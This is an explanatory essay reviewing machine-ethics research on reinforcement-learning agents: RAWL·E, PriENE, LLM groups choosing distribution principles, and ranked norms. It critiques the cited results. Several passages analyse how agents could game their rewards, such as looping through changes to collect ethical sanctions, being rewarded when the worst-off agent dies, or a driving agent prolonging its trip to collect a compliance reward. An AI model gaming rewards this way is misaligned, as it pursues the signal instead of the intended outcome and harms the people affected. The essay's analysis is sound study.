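The RAWL·E agents also developed more sharing norms, such as "IF high health, medium berries, low neighbour well-being THEN throw". In the allotment harvest, RAWL·E societies used their cooperative norms about 42 times on average, compared with 26 in the baseline. Their norms also had higher fitness, but this is weaker evidence because fitness includes *r*′, which contains the bonus for helping.

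Some of the RAWL·E norms were more general, such as throwing a berry whenever health is high. This rule leaves out who needs the berry, so an agent that followed it literally could throw food to the best-off agent. The networks can respond to everyone's well-being, so any maximin behaviour the agents have learned is in the networks, and the list of norms describes it only roughly.

### How far to trust the results

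The printed settings cannot have produced these results. An agent starts with 5.0 health and loses 0.01 per step, so after 50 steps without food it still has 4.5. No agent should die, yet the average episode ended before step 50, and an episode ends that early only when all four agents are dead. The reported minimum well-being figures, about 7 and 11 days, are also far too low, because the paper's formula gives an agent with 4.5 health 450 days left.

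The full version lists the other settings that Woodgate and colleagues tried, but none of them resolves the problem. With the harshest combination, 5.0 starting health and a loss of 0.1 per step, an unfed agent would survive until step 50, but the average baseline episode in the capabilities harvest lasted 38 steps. The starting health may be a misprint, because agents need at least 0.6 health to throw a berry, and that limit would be pointless if health never fell below 4.5. A misprint would not by itself undermine the comparison between the societies, but anyone repeating the experiment should take the settings from the published code.

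The paper also has smaller slips. Its text gives the baseline's total well-being as 20.60, which is the number of berries the RAWL·E society ate. Woodgate and colleagues also cite higher berry consumption as evidence of higher social welfare, although that difference was not significant and the rise in total well-being is better evidence. They don't explain why the 0.27 effect on the fewest berries eaten was not significant when the 0.11 effect on episode length was. With 2,000 episodes per society, one would expect both to be significant.

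A bigger limitation is that the baseline agents have no ethical sanction. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding agents for helping the worst-off leads them to do so, but not that maximin works better than another sanction that rewards helping. A bonus of 0.4 for every throw, whoever receives the berry, would also make throwing worth 0.9 and might produce much of the same sharing. Woodgate and Ajmeri later trained a maximin society alongside societies with other principles in their work on PriENE.

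The two societies differed in their rewards as well as in the sanction. To avoid giving RAWL·E agents an advantage through extra reward, Woodgate and colleagues cut those agents' reward for eating or finding a berry from 1.0 to 0.8. They also halved the penalty for a failed throw, from 0.2 to 0.1. These changes make sharing relatively more attractive even without the ethics module. A baseline with the same changes would separate their effect from the module's.

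The berry world hardly tests the cases where maximin is controversial, such as the heating example, where maximin and utilitarianism disagreed because helping Clara lowered the total. By the printed formula, a throw takes ten days from one agent and gives ten to another, so it can raise the minimum without lowering the total. A utilitarian and a follower of maximin could therefore both welcome the results of the harvest experiments. Woodgate lists more complex and realistic scenarios as future work.

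### How much of Rawls is in RAWL·E

Rawls called his principle the difference principle, and it permits social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Unlike RAWL·E, he applied it to the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, property law and economic system. He warned against confusing principles for institutions with principles for individual conduct. RAWL·E's reward also leaves out the equal liberties that Rawls put first and the fair equality of opportunity that he ranked above the difference principle.

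The allotment harvest shows why the distinction between institutions and acts matters. One agent is poor because the designers gave it a poor plot. Rawls would ask whether a system that assigns plots this way is better for the worst-off than the alternatives. RAWL·E agents can't reassign the plots or agree on a rule for sharing the harvest. They can only throw berries, one at a time, to whoever has the lowest score at that moment. This is micro ethics in a system whose main injustice is at the macro level. Chopra and Singh made a similar argument about Jean Valjean's theft.

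Woodgate and colleagues could reply that they are interested in the norms that emerge from individual acts, and that norms are a kind of institution. This would be a good reply if the norms governed later behaviour, but as printed they only describe it.

Rawls's arguments for the difference principle therefore don't automatically justify RAWL·E, though this doesn't make it wrong to reward agents for helping the worst-off. Woodgate and colleagues hope to avoid deriving an *ought* from an *is* by appealing to independently justified principles, and this gap weakens that appeal. They need a separate argument that maximin is a good rule for single acts.

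### Is maximin too cautious?

Rawls supported his principles with a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class, talents or plans. He argued that they would choose rules that make the worst-off position as good as possible, since any of them might end up in it.

Critics reply that this is too averse to risk. In their survey, Woodgate and Ajmeri illustrate the objection with two gambles. The first offers a 70% chance of winning £100 and a 30% chance of losing £30. The second offers even odds of winning or losing £10. Their expected values are

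0.7 × £100 − 0.3 × £30 = £61

0.5 × £10 − 0.5 × £10 = £0

Maximin ranks the gambles only by their worst outcomes, a loss of £30 and a loss of £10, so the second gamble comes out ahead, though few people would choose it. The economist John Harsanyi argued on similar grounds that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society should choose the rules that give the highest average welfare.

Rawls accepted that maximin is usually a bad rule for gambles. He thought it suited the choice behind the veil because people there have no reliable probabilities, can secure a satisfactory minimum and face outcomes they could not accept, such as slavery. The £61 calculation depends on knowing the 70% probability. If the odds were unknown and the possible loss were one's home, the safer gamble would look much more sensible.

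The objection applies to RAWL·E only indirectly, because its ethics module compares how agents are actually doing and involves no gamble. The corresponding objection about distribution is that maximin would accept any loss to the better-off for the slightest gain to the worst-off. RAWL·E is less strict than pure maximin because it adds a limited sanction to an agent's own reward. The sanction differs by at most 0.8 between helping and failing to help, so an agent looking only at immediate reward would never give up more than that. Nobody has given an ethical argument for that particular limit.

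### What groups choose behind a veil

Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested a version of Rawls's thought experiment on 34 groups of five students. Each group had to agree on a principle for distributing income before its members knew which income class they would be in, and the choice affected how much money they received. They could choose to maximise the lowest income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed minimum, or the average with a limit on the gap between rich and poor. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 33 groups of AI agents based on large language models.

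| Principle chosen | Human groups | AI groups |
|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum (maximin) | 1 | 0 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 |
| Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | 23 | 29 |
| Highest average with a limited gap | 2 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 |

Almost nobody chose maximin. Most groups wanted to protect the worst-off up to a certain level and then raise the average. This compromise is closer to Elessar's approach than to RAWL·E's. A builder could implement it in the ethics module by applying the maximin sanction only while some agent is below a set level of well-being, and rewarding a higher average otherwise.

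The human result is some evidence against Rawls's prediction, but the experiment lacked the features that he thought made maximin reasonable. The students had seen example distributions with the probability of each class, and the worst they could expect was a smaller payment. The AI agents received only symbolic payoffs. The berry world is arguably a better case for maximin than this experiment, because its worst-off agent may die. Deck and colleagues themselves warn against treating human consensus as proof that a norm is ethical.

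The AI result also depended heavily on the model and the language. When Deck and colleagues varied the underlying models, 14 of 33 groups using Chinese models chose maximin, compared with 4 of 33 using American ones. With personas written in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of 34 in English. A builder who lets a language model choose the principle may therefore get a different one after changing the model or translating the prompt. RAWL·E's explicit rule avoids that problem, provided the builder decides which of its two printed versions to use.

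## PriENE: combining principles that disagree

An agent that follows a single principle inherits that principle's defects. In the heating example, the utilitarian agent leaves Clara cold, and the agent that equalises well-being picks 22 degrees, where all three tenants are worse off than at 19. Using several principles could limit the damage from each, but they often recommend different actions. PriENE, which Woodgate and Ajmeri presented in a short paper in 2025, is a design for agents that learn from several principles at once.

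### From four principles to one reward

PriENE combines egoism, utilitarianism, maximin and egalitarianism. Egoism, which means seeking the best outcome for oneself, needs no extra machinery, because a deep Q-network already learns to maximise the agent's own reward, *r*. For the other three, the agent compares a figure before and after it acts. If the agents have well-being *u*₁ to *u*ₙ with mean μ, the figures are:

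- utilitarianism: the total, Σᵢ *u*ᵢ, which should rise
- maximin: the lowest score, minᵢ *u*ᵢ, which should rise
- egalitarianism: the total distance from the mean, Σᵢ |*u*ᵢ − μ|, which should fall

As in RAWL·E, each principle yields a self-directed sanction, which is positive if the principle's figure improved, negative if it worsened and zero if it stayed the same. The agent takes the mean of the three sanctions, *F*, and learns from *r*′ = *r* + *F*.

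Suppose three agents have well-being scores of (10, 10, 2). One action changes the scores to (16, 9, 2). The total rises from 22 to 27, the lowest score stays at 2, and the summed distance from the mean grows from 10.7 to 14. The sanctions are +1, 0 and −1 respectively, which cancel, so the agent learns only from its own reward. Another action changes the original scores to (10, 8, 3). The total falls to 21, the lowest score rises to 3, and the distance shrinks to 8. The sanctions are −1, +1 and +1, which average +1/3.

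The method counts whether a change makes things better or worse under each principle, but not by how much. A change from (10, 10, 2) to (3, 3, 3) also earns a sanction of a third, although the two better-off agents lose 14 points of well-being in total and the worst-off agent gains only one. A change from (10, 10, 2) to (2, 2, 2) helps nobody, yet its sanction is 0, the same as for changing nothing.

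In the heating example this works well enough. Moving to 19 degrees from either 17 or 22 earns a third, and moving away from 19 loses a third. But PriENE in effect takes a majority vote among three principles, and majority votes can form loops. For example, an agent could move from (1, 14, 15) to (3, 3, 3), then to (4, 4, 20), and back to (1, 14, 15). Every step improves the measures for two of the three principles and so earns a third. The agent could therefore collect positive sanctions forever without any net improvement. Throwing single berries is unlikely to cause such large swings, but a designer who used PriENE elsewhere would need to check for loops.

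A more worrying problem is that the formulas cover only living agents. When the worst-off agent dies, the lowest score rises and the distance from the mean shrinks. If the agent with 2 dies and the two survivors have 10 each, the total falls but the other figures improve. Read literally, the formulas give the survivors the same positive sanction for this death as for the change that raised the worst-off agent from 2 to 3. The published code may handle deaths differently. If it doesn't, the flaw affects the experiment, where agents often died.

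### The colours harvest

Woodgate and Ajmeri tested PriENE in another berry world, called the colours harvest. Each agent can collect berries of only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful than others. Woodgate and Ajmeri trained five types of agent, put each type in its own society and ran 1,000 episodes. An episode ended after 200 steps or when every agent had died. The table gives the averages. Every measure except episode length concerns the berries that agents accumulated.

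| Measure | Egoism | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | PriENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Fewest berries | 2.06 | 1.96 | 2.09 | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Most berries | 35.48 | 42.90 | 37.95 | 29.28 | 35.00 |
| Total berries | 69.12 | 77.14 | 79.51 | 65.82 | 78.64 |
| Episode length in steps | 95.08 | 100.55 | 106.20 | 94.83 | 106.85 |

Woodgate and Ajmeri stress that PriENE had less inequality than egalitarianism, a higher minimum than maximin and a higher total than utilitarianism. These comparisons are accurate but flattering, because the egalitarian society had the highest minimum and the maximin society had the highest total. Woodgate later summarised the experiment as showing that PriENE societies have higher fairness and sustainability than societies with single principles. That is too strong, since another society came first on three of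 the five measures.

PriENE's two leads are also tiny: 0.01 on the Gini index and less than one step in episode length. Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary, and they don't report the spread of the figures or any significance tests. A repeat of the experiment could easily reverse either lead.

A better argument for PriENE is that it comes close to the best result on several measures at once. Its worst-off agent accumulated 34% more than the worst-off agent in the maximin society, while its total was only 1% lower. Compared with the egalitarian society, its worst-off agent accumulated 13% less, but its total was 19% higher. If these figures hold up, they are what one would hope for from a compromise.

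The single-principle results are odd. Maximin barely raised the minimum above egoism, from 2.06 to 2.09. In the allotment harvest, RAWL·E had raised the lowest well-being by about half, but its effect on the fewest berries eaten was not significant. This discrepancy may be partly because the sanctions respond to well-being, while these measures count berries. The maximin society also ended with more total berries than the utilitarian society, because its agents lasted longer. The utilitarian agents accumulated berries slightly faster, at 0.77 per step compared with 0.75 (total berries divided by episode length).

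### The choice of a combination rule

Woodgate and Ajmeri suggest two alternatives to taking the mean of the sanctions. The result can be negative if any principle's sanction is negative, or it can be the most common sanction. The three rules can give very different results for the same changes.

| Change from (10, 10, 2) to | Mean | Negative if any is negative | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 9, 2) | 0 | −1 | three-way tie |
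| (10, 8, 3) | +1/3 | −1 | +1 |
| (3, 3, 3) | +1/3 | −1 | +1 |
| (20, 20, 4) | +1/3 | −1 | +1 |

The veto in the middle column blocks the wasteful change to (3, 3, 3), but it also penalises doubling everyone's well-being, because that doubles the distance from the mean even though the Gini index stays the same. A designer who wanted a veto would need a different measure of inequality.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that choosing such a rule is itself a moral decision. Their example is a program that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. If the program counts the factors in favour of each option, it leaves the photograph up. If it uses only the most decisive factor for each option, the options tie. If a single unfavourable factor is enough to rule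 out an option, neither option is permissible.

They also propose conditions that a rule for combining moral values should meet. One is that adding a neutral value should leave the result unchanged. PriENE's mean fails this condition if one treats the sanctions as values. Two positive sanctions have a mean of 1, but adding a third principle with a sanction of 0 reduces it to 2/3. Woodgate and Ajmeri plan to add more principles, and each one that usually gives 0 would shrink *F* relative to the agent's own reward, so adding ethical principles could make the agent more selfish. Summing the sanctions would avoid this.

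People disagree about morality, just as principles conflict. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, describes three kinds of response to moral disagreement. Moral solutions apply a theory or set of principles and largely ignore the details of the disagreement. Compromise solutions feed people's views into a fair procedure, such as a vote. Epistemic solutions treat those views as evidence about what is morally true.

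In Robinson's terms, PriENE is closer to a moral solution than to a compromise solution, because it compromises between principles and no one is consulted. The mean is part of the morality that the designer imposes. In a compromise solution for the house, the designer would ask Ann, Ben and Clara how to weigh the principles.

An epistemic solution might give each theory a probability and choose the action with the highest expected moral value. Unlike PriENE, this takes sizes into account. Suppose each of the three principles has a probability of one third, and one point on each of their figures matters equally. The changes from (10, 10, 2) then score

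(10, 8, 3): (−1 + 1 + 2.67) / 3 = 0.89

(3, 3, 3): (−13 + 1 + 10.67) / 3 = −0.44

The agent would accept the mild sacrifice and reject the wasteful one. However, it is contentious to assume that a point of equality is worth a point of total well-being, and PriENE avoids this assumption by using only directions.

Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest but does not say which of the other two is better in general. People can also disagree about the procedure, and about how to settle that disagreement, so a designer has to choose a starting point. Robinson advises minimising moral risk, meaning the chance of making a moral mistake and what would be lost by it. This suggests that PriENE need not use the same rule for every decision, though it doesn't determine which rule to use. For example, a veto makes more sense when a mistake could kill someone than when it would leave a room slightly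 cold.

### Prohibitions and ranked norms

Whichever rule produces *F*, the agent adds it to *r*, so a large enough gain outweighs any fixed penalty. If cutting off Clara's heating carries a penalty of 1 but saves money worth 3 in reward, the agent gains 2 by doing it. A prohibition would rule out the action regardless of the saving. Averaging also weakens the sanctions. With RAWL·E's reward figures, throwing a berry would be worth 0.63 if the agent received a third of the full 0.4 sanction, while eating it is worth 0.8. The agent would eat the berry unless later rewards made up the difference.

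Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that a single reward signal leaves room for only one kind of moral reason. They draw on metanormative theory, which studies what moral, legal, prudential and other standards have in common. In their example, you promised to meet a friend for dinner but must save a drowning child instead. Saving the child is right, but the promise remains a reason, which helps explain why you feel you should apologise. PriENE computes three separate sanctions, but the agent averages them and adds *r*, and its network learns only from the result, so the network's output can't show which principle favoured an action.

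Knoks and Slavkovik also want the moral reward kept separate from the reward for self-interest, so that there is a standard for calling a policy moral. They criticize an earlier Pac-Man system for blending the two. PriENE's *r*′ also blends them, though a designer could still judge a trained agent by *F* alone.

One alternative is to keep the objectives separate and rank them. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) does this for norms, using multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). The agent learns to estimate future violations of each norm separately, along with its ordinary reward. The designer ranks the norms, and the method looks for the policies that violate the top norm least, then, among those, the ones that violate the next norm least, and so on.

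Their test case is a merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. Its highest-ranked norm is to reach the market before sunset, and the next is to stay out of dangerous areas. Every route to the market crosses at least one dangerous area. With only the norm against danger, the merchant circles near home until time runs out. With both norms ranked, it crosses one dangerous area to reach the market and avoids another, even though crossing that one would yield more resources.

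The trained merchant still maximises a single weighted sum. Before training, an algorithm finds the policies that are best under at least one set of weights, then calculates the smallest weights that make the policy with the right priorities score highest. The weights were 15.5 for the market norm and 57.5 for the lower-ranked danger norm. They reflect how much penalty each norm needs in this environment, and the merchant already earns rewards for going to market. A weighted sum can therefore enforce priorities if its weights are calculated for the environment, but a fixed sanction like PriENE's doesn't guarantee this.

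The calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory for this small map, and the computation required can grow exponentially. The method also uses a table of values instead of a neural network, so it would need further work before it could handle agents like PriENE's.

Neufeld and colleagues penalise violations but don't reward compliance. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), which Neufeld and Ciabattoni wrote for a wider audience, explains why. A driving agent rewarded for complying with "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" would also collect the reward when there were no pedestrians, so it might prolong its journey to collect more. PriENE's positive sanctions depend on changes in well-being, so they avoid this problem but not the loop described above.

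Knoks and Slavkovik object to ranking principles in a fixed order because this makes one consideration outrank another in every situation, whereas most philosophers think the order can depend on the case. If the house ranked Clara's comfort above the bill, her slightest discomfort would justify any expense, while ranking the bill first could leave her in a freezing room. A more sensible design would forbid temperatures below a safe minimum and allow trade-offs above it. Woodgate plans something similar, combining the promotion of ethical behaviour with the explicit prevention of unethical outcomes.

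### From individual agents to governance

RAWL·E and PriENE both put ethics inside individual agents and let each agent see everyone's well-being. A real heating agent would have to infer how cold Clara feels from what it can observe, and she might not want the other tenants' agents to know. Woodgate and Ajmeri list inference from local information as future work, along with larger populations and societies whose agents follow different principles. PriENE is in one respect further from macro ethics than RAWL·E, because RAWL·E records norms, while Woodgate and Ajmeri leave norms in PriENE to later research.

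Ajmeri also returns to the governance of whole systems in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), which describes a sociotechnical system as in equilibrium when its norms align with its members' values. When they don't align, the organisation can revise its norms or the members can reflect on their values. Suppose the house forbids anyone to touch the thermostat after midnight, and Clara keeps breaking the rule because she is cold. Her repeated violations are evidence of misalignment, though a single one may be noise. The tenants could then change the rule, or Clara could reconsider how much warmth matters to her compared with the others' sleep and money.

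Ajmeri and colleagues propose a research agenda and have not built a system. They set out six challenges:

- representing norms and values in comparable terms
- measuring how far they diverge
- finding the point at which divergence triggers change
- matching the pace of change in norms, values and the environment
- revising norms in light of values
- helping members reflect on their values

This is much closer to Chopra and Singh's ethics in the large, and Singh co-wrote the paper. Here the rules of the house can change, whereas a PriENE agent can only choose its next action.

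However, an equilibrium can be unjust. If Clara gives up and decides that warmth doesn't matter to her, the house moves towards equilibrium while she stays cold. Ajmeri and colleagues want measures that account for minority values, fair procedures for choosing among revisions, and reflection that respects autonomy. But they don't call for a principle such as maximin to judge the outcome in any of their six challenges. The tenants could use one, for example by checking how a new rule would affect the worst-off tenant before they adopt it. This would return the principles to governance, the use Woodgate and Ajmeri first proposed for them.

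Woodgate's doctoral research, as she described it in 2025, moves partly in this direction. She plans to study how context affects which principles or combinations are appropriate, and how agents can account for stakeholders' beliefs when reasonable people disagree. Later, she wants to involve the people affected and examine differences in power, such as when many agents' decisions affect one person. Either kind of work could move PriENE from a moral solution towards a compromise in Robinson's sense.

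She also wants agents to explain their decisions. *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 workshop paper by Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, proposes that a useful explanation must be truthful and help the listener to understand or predict the thing explained. PriENE's separate sanctions could supply part of such an explanation if the agent stored them. Clara's agent could then tell Ben that moving from 17 to 19 degrees lowers the total but raises the lowest score and reduces inequality.

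That would explain one decision by one agent. Woodgate and colleagues point out that one can't always infer a system's behaviour from its individual agents, and that an institution may need a different kind of explanation. If Clara asks why she is cold every winter, the answer may depend on who wrote the house rules and who can change them. More information doesn't always help either. In a traffic example they cite, telling every queuing driver about an extra road can lengthen everyone's delay. PriENE's assumption that every agent sees everyone's well-being is therefore a design choice that needs justification, even where the technology makes it possible.
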